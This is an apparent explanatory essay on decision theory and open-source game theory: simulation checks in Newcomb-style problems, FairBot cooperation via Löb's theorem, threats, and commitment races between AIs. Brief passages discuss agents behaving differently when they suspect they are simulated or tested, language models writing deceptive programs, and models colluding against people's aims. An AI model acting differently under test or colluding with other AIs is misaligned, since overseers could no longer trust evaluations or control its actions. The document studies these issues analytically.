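Even an unreliable check might be better than none. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures. The real agent and its simulated copy use the same check, and each takes both boxes if it thinks it is real and only B otherwise. Let e be the chance that the copy thinks it is real, and f the chance that the real agent thinks it is simulated.

Box B is then full with probability 1 − e, and the real agent also takes the $1,000 in box A with probability 1 − f. If the check costs c dollars, the real agent gets an average of

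1,000,000(1 − e) + 1,000(1 − f) − c

dollars. An agent that always takes only B gets $1,000,000. Checking is therefore better when

e < (1 − f)/1,000 − c/1,000,000.

Suppose the check is free and f is 5%. Checking is worthwhile only if e is below 0.095%, so it is a mistake if the copy is wrong about itself once in a thousand times. A cost of $100 would lower the limit to 0.085%, and a check that cost $1,000 or more would never be worthwhile.

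Suppose Omega puts $900,000 in box A instead. The limit on e becomes 0.9(1 − f), minus the same allowance for cost. With f still at 5%, a free check is worth making as long as e is below 85.5%. The table shows the results in each case for a poor check, where the copy half the time thinks it is real.

| Money in box A | Always taking only B | Using the poor check | Highest e at which checking breaks even |
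|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,950 | 0.095% |
| $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,355,000 | 85.5% |

The ratio between the two sums determines whether a free check is worthwhile. If Omega multiplied both sums by a thousand, the limits on e would stay the same, though the agent could afford a more expensive check. Large stakes alone are therefore not enough reason for an agent to check whether it is in a simulation. For a free check to be worthwhile, the real agent must be at least a thousand times as likely as its copy to conclude that it is real if box A holds $1,000, but only about 1.11 times as likely if the box holds $900,000.

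If a check gives no information, both agents are equally likely to think they are real, so e equals 1 − f. Such a check never helps as long as A holds less than B.

The memory test can fail badly if Omega simulates hardware errors. Suppose real hardware suffers ten random errors a day on average, and the agent concludes that it is real if it finds at least one from the past day. If Omega's simulation has no errors, the copy never thinks it is real, and the real agent mistakes itself for the copy only about once in 22,000 times. But if Omega adds errors at the normal rate, the copy nearly always thinks it is real and takes both boxes, so box B is almost always empty. With $1,000 in box A, the real agent then averages about $1,045. The agent should therefore rely on this test only if it is more than 99.9% sure that Omega left out the errors, which seems unlikely for a predictor able to simulate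 the agent's mind.

### Predictors that don't run the program

A predictor may also work out what a program will do without running it, much as a mathematician can prove that a program never prints an even number. No copy then exists that could notice it was in a simulation. In Newcomb's problem, if such a predictor works out that the visitor's program takes both boxes when it is in the real room, the predictor leaves box B empty and the visitor gets $1,000.

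*notes on can you control the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why being sure that one is real is little help here. It distinguishes a whole person, who has felt the wind on her face, from the decision algorithm she uses for a simple problem. The predictor never had access to the whole person, but it may well have worked out what the algorithm would output. Because the forecast depended on the algorithm, she can be certain that she is real and still have reason to take one box.

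More generally, tests tell us less about a system whose conduct depends on whether it thinks someone is testing it.

### Telling one program from another

An agent can try to differ from the program Omega simulated instead of looking for flaws in the simulation. One commenter proposed adding a random bit to each TDT agent's program in advance, dividing the agents into two kinds. In Problem 2, where Omega puts the prize in whichever of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to take, the first kind would always take box 1 and the second kind box 2. If Omega simulated the first kind, the other nine boxes would tie, and the prize would go in the lowest-numbered of them, box 2. If it simulated the second kind, the prize would go in box 1. An agent that didn't know which kind Omega had simulated would win half the time instead of one time in ten, and a CDT agent would do no better.

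However, Omega could simulate a TDT agent that had not yet received its random bit. That agent would take box 1 or box 2, each half the time. Omega would then put the prize in box 3, and no TDT agent would win it.

A follow-up to *Problematic Problems for TDT* analyses several of these ideas. An agent doesn't need a random bit, since it can calculate a "favourite number", 1 or 2, from the text of its own program. But this method fails if Omega shows every agent, including the simulated one, the program it simulated. An agent that sees its own program can then only choose among the ten boxes at random, and any other agent can take box 1 and win.

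The follow-up and its comments also discuss a version in which TDT agents do much better. Omega simulates a randomly chosen TDT agent and shows the visitor that agent's program, but it showed the simulated agent a different program, also chosen at random. Each agent calculates an "unlucky number" from 1 to 10 from the text of its own program. If the program it sees has a different unlucky number, the agent nearly always takes the box with that number and never the box with its own. If the numbers match, it chooses almost at random, but is slightly less likely to take that box than any other. The simulated agent is therefore always least likely to take the box with its own unlucky number, so the prize is there. The visitor can calculate this number too, and nine times in ten it differs from the visitor's own, so the visitor almost always wins. Otherwise the visitor wins about one time in ten,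 so its overall chance is about 91%.

These problems look very similar, but a TDT agent's chance of winning ranges from 0% to 91%, depending on which program Omega simulates and what Omega reveals. An agent would need to know these details to choose a good strategy.

For Problem 1, the follow-up considers an agent that takes both boxes only if it can prove that it isn't the simulated agent. Omega could make this easy by revealing the full state of both programs, including their beliefs, values and limits on time and memory. The agent would compare the two and take only B if they matched exactly. This comparison has the same limits as the name that set Bob apart from Alice. It doesn't help an agent whose program matches the simulated one, or any TDT agent if Omega says only that it picked some TDT program at random.

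Comparing programs may also make it harder to cooperate. If TDT agents treated every small difference in their programs as proof that their choices were unconnected, they would cooperate only with exact copies. With the payoffs from the psychological twins, each agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so two near-copies that defected would each get $999,000 less than if both had cooperated. An agent that gained $1,000 from the same habit in Problem 1 would have to play it 999 times to make up that difference.

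Some participants thought that near-copies such as Alice and Bob could avoid this loss by comparing their situations as well as their programs, since their positions are the same in a prisoner's dilemma but different in Problem 1. The distinction is sensible, but nobody in the discussion turned it into a general rule. According to the follow-up, finding out whether such a rule works would take a formal analysis.

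The follow-up also describes agents that would give up $999,000 in Problem 1 to stop CDT agents from finishing ahead, in the hope that TDT would eventually become the most common theory. One commenter pointed out that an ordinary TDT agent would already do this if it expected holding back its rivals to be worth the money, and that otherwise it has no reason to.

### A duplicate that no check can rule out

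In some cases, an agent can be sure in advance that no check will work. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a secure base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. At every moment the duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

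Dr. Evil can look out of the window, test his equipment or search his memory, but the duplicate will get the same results from the same tests. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. More generally, an agent should give equal probability to any two positions in the same world that it could not tell apart. If Dr. Evil thinks torture would be worse than giving up his plans, he should surrender.

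Elga admits that this conclusion makes him uneasy, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance. Suppose he had installed 200 brains in vats at his base, each with the same experiences as his own, and arranged to have each one tortured if it surrendered. When the message arrived, he could be any of 202 individuals, with a 99% chance of being one of the brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains that would suffer if they didn't surrender, and Dr. Evil could then create millions of his own.

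Elga defends equal probabilities with a story about Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version of the story, only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a probability of 10%. Together with two less controversial premises, this implies that when both men wake up, each should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

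Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. Suppose that, if both men woke up, Al would be 90% sure that he was Al. If he then learned that only one of them had woken, his probability for heads should rise to

(0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%.

The probability stays at 10% only if he began with equal probabilities, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga replied by email that the premise about the coin could be plausible without argument, but Azhar and colleagues don't find it plausible on its own. They still think equal probabilities are reasonable when nothing favours either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough.

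Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects Elga's principle altogether. He thinks it treats having no basis for a probability as a reason to choose a particular one. He also shows that it gives contradictory answers when there are infinitely many duplicates. Suppose each duplicate has a whole number written on each leg in invisible ink, and every pair of numbers occurs once. Whatever the number on a duplicate's left leg, only finitely many numbers are no larger, and infinitely many are larger. By the principle, she should be certain that the number on her right leg is larger. But if she starts with her right leg, she should be certain that the left number is at least as large.

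Weatherson adds that some philosophers count what a person knows as part of their evidence, even if a duplicate in another situation would feel the same. On this view, the real Dr. Evil may have evidence that he is on the moon, which his duplicate lacks. But this wouldn't help a program in Problem 1. If the real agent and its copy receive the same inputs, they will get the same test results and make the same choice between taking both boxes and taking only B, even if their evidence differs in this sense.

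The correct probabilities matter more to an updateful agent. Suppose Omega simulates a CDT agent to predict its choice in Newcomb's problem, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is simulated, taking only box B causes the real agent to gain $1,000,000. If it is real, taking only box B loses $1,000. A CDT agent that cares about the real agent's winnings therefore expects a net gain of $499,500 from taking only box B, without using TDT. If it were certain that it was real, it would take both boxes.

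An updateless Dr. Evil might not surrender, because he would judge his policies as he would have before the message arrived. He knew then which person he was, and if he cared only about that person, he would have planned to ignore any threat to a duplicate. The Force would then gain nothing by threatening someone it knew to be updateless. If it made the threat anyway, the duplicate would follow the same plan and suffer for it.

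### Faulty hardware

A simulated agent may run on hardware that works perfectly, and a real one may run on failing hardware. An agent checks for faults to find out whether its hardware is running its program correctly, which matters even if no predictor is involved.

Repeating a calculation is a simple way for an agent to check its hardware. Suppose a machine gets the wrong answer 1% of the time, and errors in separate runs are independent. If it runs the calculation three times and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong at most 0.03% of the time. If a mistake would cost $1,000,000, the two extra runs are worth about $9,700. If a mistake would cost $10, they are worth about 10 cents. An agent should therefore check its hardware more carefully when more is at stake. Repetition could still miss an error if all three runs use the same damaged part, or if the part that compares the answers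 is damaged.

Checking for faults usually makes an agent easier to predict. A predictor that simulates the program on working hardware will forecast the choice the program is supposed to make, and the check makes the real machine more likely to make that choice. By contrast, an agent that acts differently when it thinks it is simulated is trying to make the forecast wrong.

Hardware faults also limit how accurately anyone can predict a machine's choices. If random errors make a machine carry out the wrong choice once in a billion times, a predictor that knows only the decision procedure can't achieve the Bomb case's error rate of one in a trillion trillion. It would also have to know enough about the hardware to predict those errors.

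Proofs about decision procedures generally leave this problem out. In their work on when an agent can trust its later self, Demski and colleagues say that the details of the hardware don't matter as long as it runs the software faithfully. They also assume that any change the agent makes to itself works exactly as intended. These simplifications are reasonable in a theory of ideal agents, but an engineer applying the results would have to show separately that both assumptions held.

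*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the wider problem of agents that are part of the world they act on. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, the agent and its environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards, so nothing in the environment can alter the agent's calculations. A physical agent has no such protection, and it may also face threats from within. For example, while searching for a good plan, it might set up a subsystem that pursues a different goal and becomes powerful enough to cause harm. Running the main program three times wouldn't reveal this, because the hardware would be running the program correctly.

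### Programs that read each other

An agent may want others to know exactly how it decides, since this can make them willing to cooperate. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had explored related ideas in the 1980s. Researchers now call the field open-source game theory, after software whose code anyone may inspect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that company bylaws, constitutions and an AI model's weights could play the same role as a program if the other players can examine them.

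In a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, a simple program could cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two exact copies would both cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But a single extra space in one program would make both defect. LessWrong contributors call such programs CliqueBots, and participants in the 2012 discussion saw them as the danger of agents that compare source code.

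*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a more flexible, proof-based approach that Mihaly Barasz and colleagues developed at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

At first sight, two FairBots seem to get stuck, each waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. They escape because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem concerns any statement P and any formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument for two copies of FairBot in a few steps:

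1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P will be true. The system can prove this by reading FairBot's program.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof, and both cooperate.

FairBot doesn't need its opponent to be an exact copy of itself, because a proof can show that a program will cooperate even if its code is different. An opponent also can't trick FairBot into cooperating alone, because a system that proves only true statements can't prove that a program will cooperate when it is going to defect. With the payoffs from the psychological twins, FairBot does as follows.

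| FairBot's opponent | What happens | FairBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Another FairBot | Both cooperate | $1,000,000 |
| A program that always defects | Both defect | $1,000 |
| A program that always cooperates | Both cooperate | $1,000,000 |
| A CliqueBot | Both defect | $1,000 |

FairBot could get $1,001,000 in the third row by defecting, so it doesn't always earn the most. No real computer could run it as described, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the argument to programs with a limited search, if the limit is high enough. The 2026 paper on collusion goes further by using a computer to check proofs about such programs, which it describes as the first work of its kind.

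Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. The earlier simulations then copy that move in turn, so both players cooperate. With a 1% probability, this takes about a hundred rounds of simulation on average.

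An opponent that could detect simulation would undermine this arrangement by cooperating whenever the other program simulated it and defecting in the real game, where it would get $1,001,000 and the other program would get nothing. The formal theory rules this out because a program's output depends only on the text it reads. A real machine also has a clock, a memory and other inputs, so its opponent would have to verify that the machine ignores them when choosing.

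### Language models and proof of which program runs

Researchers have recently started testing AI systems in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to predict and classify programs' strategies, and to submit programs that competed in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some aimed to maximise the model's own payoff, and some were deceptive, so access to the code didn't guarantee honest play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner still think such games are useful for studying how cooperation develops and for encouraging it.

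People who rely on AI models may not always want them to cooperate with each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* warns that models could collude to pursue aims that conflict with what people want. It also points out that the classical theory assumes each program has its opponent's exact code, which may not be true of real systems. If a language model submits a short program to a game, the organisers can hold it to that program, but this is little evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

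Outside a game with trusted organisers, an agent has a reason to lie about its program, because it gains most by defecting when others believe it will cooperate. In a LessWrong discussion of how AIs might solve this problem, one commenter suggested a trusted device that reports whether a program's text matches what the machine is actually running. Another pointed out that it isn't enough for each side to receive the other's program. A player could secretly damage the equipment so that his own program always receives a garbled version of its opponent. His program would then take the opponent for a defector and defect, while the opponent would read an apparently cooperative program and cooperate.

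Each side therefore needs to know that the other has received its program correctly, and that the other knows this too. A commenter proposed that the two programs exchange a long series of random ones and zeros over a secure channel. Each would cooperate only after receiving an agreed number of ones before a deadline. To cheat, a player would have to cut the connection when the other program had received enough ones and his own had not. He couldn't read the messages, so he would have to guess when to do this, and both sides could make his chance of success as small as they liked by requiring more ones.

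It also matters whether the recipient can refuse the proof. One commenter compared a device that sends the other side proof of a program, even if unwanted, with one that works only if both sides agree to use it. With the first device, an agent could rewrite itself to accept only a deal that heavily favoured it, and then prove it had done so. An opponent that followed CDT would have to accept the deal or get nothing.

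## Threats and the race to commit first

An agent that proves it will accept only a lopsided deal is using a tactic that the economist Thomas Schelling described long before anyone applied it to programs. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this, so she won't believe him if he says he would pay at most $16,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she has to accept that price.

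The buyer gains because he has removed some of his own options and the seller can see that he has. The tactic fails if she never learns of the bet, if she can find the third party and pay him a small sum to cancel it, or if she has already bound herself to accept no less than $19,000. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having the idea as a graduate student and then repeatedly seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

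### Why giving in attracts threats

The buyer's bet harms nobody unless the sale falls through. A threat is a harsher kind of commitment. Parfit (1984) calls an announced punishment a threat only if it would hurt both the target and the person who carries it out. If it would hurt only the target, he calls it a warning.

According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the feasibility of a threat depends on how much it would harm the target, what it would cost the threatener to follow through, and how much he demands. A simple calculation shows how the last two matter. Suppose he demands D dollars, always carries out the threat if the target refuses, and loses C dollars by doing so. If the target gives in with probability y, he gains an average of

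yD − (1 − y)C

dollars, so the threat is worth making only if y is above C/(C + D). If he demands $10,000 and following through would cost him $2,500, y must be above 20%. An agent that always gives in is worth $10,000 to anyone able to make this threat, while one that always refuses costs the threatener $2,500. The harm to the target isn't in the formula, but it affects y, because an updateful agent gives in whenever the harm would be worse than the demand.

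In a case Parfit calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer move him. The robber can still hurt the family, but threatening them won't get the safe opened. Parfit says that on any plausible theory it would be irrational for the man not to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is also irrational.

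The drug helps only if the robber notices its effects. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, he writes in *The Art of Commitment* that a nation's reputation for being rational and cool-headed doesn't always help it deter an enemy.

Parfit then imagines a world in which nobody can lie convincingly and everyone acts purely in their own interest. Someone who became a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, could demand the largest share of every joint profit, or even enslave the others. The others' best defence would be to become "threat-ignorers", who never give in to threats, since a threat-fulfiller would gain nothing by threatening them.

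In one of Parfit's examples, two people share a desert island, and one of them, a threat-fulfiller with a bomb, forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave makes himself a threat-ignorer, lets his master see the change, and wins his freedom. But one day the master forgets that the former slave now ignores threats, and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it in this case, much as MacAskill would say of the agent in the Bomb problem. Parfit (2001) adds that a belief can be useful to hold and still be false.

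The story also shows that deterrence depends on the threatener's memory and attention as well as on the target's resolve. Parfit notes that the master foolishly failed to announce beforehand that he would ignore any change in his slave's disposition. If he had, the slave's becoming a threat-ignorer would probably have killed them both. Each man's best disposition depended on what the other had already committed to do.

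### Resisting a bully in Chicken

Game theorists study this kind of conflict with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver's payoffs are:

| The driver's choice | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Go straight | 4 | 0 |

If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, she can no longer swerve. An agent that responds optimally to what it sees will then swerve, because swerving gets it 1 and crashing gets it 0. She gets 4, whereas each would have got 3 if both had swerved. Anyone who can predict that the agent will respond this way can do the same to it.

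The agent can prevent this by crashing only some of the time. Suppose it swerves when the other driver keeps her wheel, but goes straight with probability r when she throws it out. A bully then averages 4(1 − r), compared with the 3 she would get by swerving. At r = 1/4 she gains nothing by bullying, and at any higher r she does worse than if she had swerved. If she bullies anyway at r = 1/4, the agent averages 0.75, which is 0.25 less than it would get by always swerving. Leaving part of a threat to chance is an old idea, and Schelling (1980) has a chapter on randomising promises and threats.

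Resistance is wasted on a driver who would go straight whatever the agent did. Contributors to LessWrong compare such drivers to boulders rolling down a hill. Suppose that, of the drivers who would go straight against an agent that always yields, a share b are bullies who can predict the agent's policy and will swerve if bullying doesn't pay. The rest are boulders. The agent's average payoffs are then:

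| Policy when the other driver has committed | Average payoff | Better than always yielding if |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 1 | – |
| Go straight just over a quarter of the time | about 0.75 + 2.25b | b is above about 11% |
| Always go straight | 3b | b is above about 33% |

Unless every one of these drivers is a bully, going straight a quarter of the time is better than always going straight, because it deters the same people and leads to fewer crashes with boulders.

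However, the agent must be willing to drive straight even after the other driver has thrown out their steering wheel, when doing so can only make its own result worse. An updateful agent will do this only if it has bound itself beforehand, while an updateless agent will do it if its prior puts enough weight on bullies who can read its policy. The bully must also be able to verify the policy, which is hard because it requires proving which program a machine is running.

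### How a race begins

Resistance works against a bully who hasn't yet committed. It is much less useful if both sides commit before either has learned about the other. Schelling illustrates this danger with a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter in a culture where an oath is absolutely binding once signed. If their letters cross in the post, the buyer may have sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, so there is no sale.

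Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applies this to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards: they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they will usually give in to a credible threat themselves. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. An agent of this kind adapts to any commitment it knows about, so whoever commits first can largely control what it does.
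2. Learning that the other side has committed can therefore hurt it. If it hadn't known, and the other side had realised this, the commitment would have been too dangerous to make.
3. Working out what the other side is likely to do is also a way of learning about it, so even private thought can have this effect.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns or thinks much more.
5. If both do so in ignorance of each other, neither will give way when they meet.

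Schelling had noticed the second step in ordinary bargaining. If everyone knows that one party can't receive messages, the other party can't deter him by making a commitment, and this may give him the advantage.

The payoffs in Chicken show why the fourth step can look reasonable. Suppose an agent must decide whether to throw out its steering wheel before it looks at the other driver. Let q be the probability it assigns to the other driver being uncommitted and ready to yield if she sees that it has committed. If the agent commits, it gets 4 when she yields and 0 when she has committed too, for an average of 4q. If it waits, it gets 3 when she is also waiting and 1 when she has committed, for an average of 1 + 2q. Committing is therefore better whenever q is above one half. If two agents both put q at 80%, each expects 3.2 from committing and 2.6 from waiting, so both commit and get 0.

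Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it knows about the other agent when it commits, not on clock time. *The Commitment Races problem* describes each agent as having its own timeline, along which it learns about others and makes commitments. An agent built a century after its rival could still commit "first" if it did so before learning anything about the rival.

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo thinks these agents have a strong incentive to do it early. But no real agent can work out every consequence of its policy beforehand. It has to decide how long to think before it commits, and the race to commit first pushes it to think for less time.

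### Two reasonable policies that clash

Agents in such a race need not be greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying severely but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

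To see how much these can differ, suppose the AIs must divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. The first can use at most $50, while the second can use any amount.

| Standard | First AI gets | Second AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $33.33 | $66.67 |

If each AI insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to $116.67. Each believes it is only defending itself against a bully. They may have made their commitments years before they meet, and if neither can change its policy, explaining the misunderstanding won't help.

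Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and that others might find its commitments easier to believe. It might also have less reason to fear retaliation or damage to its reputation. And people do fight, especially where no authority can restrain them. These are reasons for concern, but they don't show how often such conflicts would occur, and he says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. He adds that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

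### Soto's trade-off

Soto argued in February 2024 that the difficulty also arises without threats. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for the $100 if the digit is even, and that it chose this digit without knowing whether it was even. An agent that already knows the digit is even, and acts on this, will refuse to pay, so it gives up a policy that looked worth $450 before it learned the digit. Yet learning mathematics helps an agent in many other situations, most of which it can't foresee.

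An AI that can't foresee every situation it will face has to trade better responses against exposure to exploitation. In Chicken, a driver who looks before choosing avoids crashes, but anyone who knows this can make her swerve by committing to go straight. An AI that could foresee every situation wouldn't face this tradeoff. It could plan to use a digit it knows when a quiz show host asked for it and ignore the digit when Omega asked for money.

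Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If its method of deciding depends on everything it has learned, others can exploit that method. Otherwise, the agent has settled in advance what to ignore, and it may have chosen badly.

Soto therefore thinks that no rule for making this trade-off can be right for every prior. The earlier figures support this. An agent should resist some of the time if it thinks 20% of committed drivers are bullies, but yield if it thinks only 5% are. An agent that expects nearly everyone to wait and yield should throw out its own wheel. Each follows the best policy given its prior, but if two of the last kind meet, they crash.

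Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Many people expect superintelligences to find outcomes that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no side could do better without another doing worse. That would rule out a crash, since both drivers would prefer to swerve. But Soto thinks cleverer agents may find better ways of taking a larger share as well as better ways of cooperating. As a program improves at the board game Go, it can beat a person more easily but not a copy of itself, and he thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. He put the chance that most superintelligences would be highly updateless in the same way, and would easily avoid such races, below 50%.

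### Replies to Soto

Yudkowsky thinks an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant unless someone punishes it for learning, and he added that nobody should be able to gain by punishing it. In Chicken, the driver who resists a quarter of the time meets this condition, because a bully who tries to exploit her watching the other car averages no more than 3. She can therefore watch as closely as she likes.

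Soto answered that agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash, much as they may disagree about what is fair. In the $100 example, each AI would think it was preventing the other from gaining by bullying, and they would still fight. Soto said he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would come to share a standard.

Another participant replied that choosing a decision theory is itself a strategic move. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to play Chicken, and each program can read the other. If Alice's program swerves whenever it finds that Bob's will go straight, Bob does best to submit a program that always and obviously goes straight. Alice should instead write a program that first looks for a fair joint plan. If that fails, the program should keep Bob's average payoff slightly below what the fair plan would have given him, and get as much as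 it can for Alice within that limit.

With our payoffs, the fair plan is for both drivers to swerve, which gives Bob 3. To hold Bob to 2.9 if his program commits to going straight, Alice's program must also go straight 27.5% of the time, which leaves her an average of 0.725. Bob would therefore do better to write a program that cooperates. The same policy removes the motive to race to commit first. Suppose everyone who waits goes straight against a committed driver a quarter of the time, and let q be the chance that the other driver is waiting. Committing early then brings an average of 3q, while waiting brings 0.75 + 2.25q, which is higher unless q is 1.

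Soto accepted that such policies could help in practice, but asked why Alice should want to go straight once she knows that Bob will. He suggested that she would need to care about fairness for its own sake, or about what happens in hypothetical cases. Bob might also punish anyone whose standard of fairness is too far from his own. Whether Alice's policy is wise depends, again, on what she believes about people like Bob.

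Even so, a proportionate response can make disagreements about fairness much less likely to prevent a deal. Suppose the first AI demands $50 and the second thinks the first is entitled to only $33.33. If the second accepts slightly less than two-thirds of the time, the first averages just under $33.33 and gains nothing by demanding more than that. The deal fails about a third of the time, but it would fail every time if both AIs committed rigidly to their own standards. When their standards differ only slightly, the risk of failure is small. If the first AI had demanded $35, the second could have accepted about 95% of the time.

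Some writers have hoped for a stronger result. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), at first relied on the idea that an agent can resist another's influence by committing before simulating it. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument, but still claimed that the proposed solution would stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

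### The Extortion War

Soto saw reasons why competition might favour either aggressive or cautious dispositions. An agent that commits to being aggressive stakes everything on its prior, and may not last as long as a more cautious agent that adapts to what it meets. But the cautious agent may lose most of its resources to extortion. *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a mock folk tale based on a sketch by Jessica Taylor, shows how which disposition does better can depend on which other agents are in the population.

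Agents meet at random, and each names a number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, both agents get what they named; otherwise both get nothing. Agents that earn more leave more descendants. At first, all the agents follow CDT and name 5. Then 9-bots, which always name 9, enter the population. A CDT agent that meets a 9-bot names 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

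Let c be the share of ceedeetee in the population. Ceedeetee average 5c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 4c, and the 9-bots average 9c, because they get nothing from each other. The 9-bots therefore spread until the two averages are equal, at c = 1/5. Everyone then averages 1.8, down from 5 when the whole population was ceedeetee.

A ceedeetee called Funk-tunul, whose name suggests functional decision theory, now starts announcing 9 to other ceedeetee, who respond by naming 1. She still names 1 to the 9-bots. She averages 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so she has many descendants, who name 5 to one another. If she had defied the 9-bots from the start, she would have averaged 1.8 and had no advantage.

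Once her descendants are numerous, they also strengthen their rivals when they give in to the 9-bots. Suppose the population is 10% ceedeetee, 20% funk-tunul and 70% 9-bots.

| Funk-tunul policy towards 9-bots | Funk-tunul average | 9-bot average | Ceedeetee average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Name 9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Defiance lowers the payoff of each funk-tunul by 0.7, but of each 9-bot by 1.8. If the funk-tunul keep giving in, the ceedeetee die out and the funk-tunul take their place as a fifth of a population whose average payoff is 1.8. If the funk-tunul all defy the 9-bots, the 9-bots will eventually die out and the funk-tunul will get 5 from every meeting.

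In the tale, the funk-tunul change their policy as they become more common. The author admitted in a note that the model doesn't produce this change, because giving in always brings them a higher payoff in the current generation. No policy will make an individual 9-bot name a lower number. One commenter pointed out that the change does follow if the funk-tunul want to increase their share of the population relative to the 9-bots. The commenter thought CDT agents with that aim would behave the same way, so the difference may lie in the agents' goals rather than their decision theory.

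Another commenter asked why the ceedeetee didn't commit to naming 5 from the beginning. If they all had, the 9-bots would have earned nothing and died out. But once the population was one-fifth ceedeetee and four-fifths 9-bots, a single agent that always named 5 would average only 1.0, against 1.8 for everyone else, and would leave fewer descendants. If all the ceedeetee switched together, they would also average 1.0 at first, but the 9-bots would get nothing.

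One commenter also asked how a ceedeetee could tell what kind of opponent she was facing. Funk-tunul does well because others believe her when she announces 9, and because she can recognise a 9-bot. A ceedeetee who spoke first could have announced 9 to Funk-tunul.

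## Revising a commitment when new possibilities come into view

An agent that hurries to commit before its rivals do may not have thought of every kind of rival it could meet. If it later thinks of one that would have changed its plan, it could keep the commitment anyway, or it could give up updateless choice and respond only to what it now believes. Some writers defend a position in between, in which the agent keeps following the policy that is best by its prior but replaces the prior when it discovers a possibility the prior left out.

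### Learning a fact and conceiving a possibility

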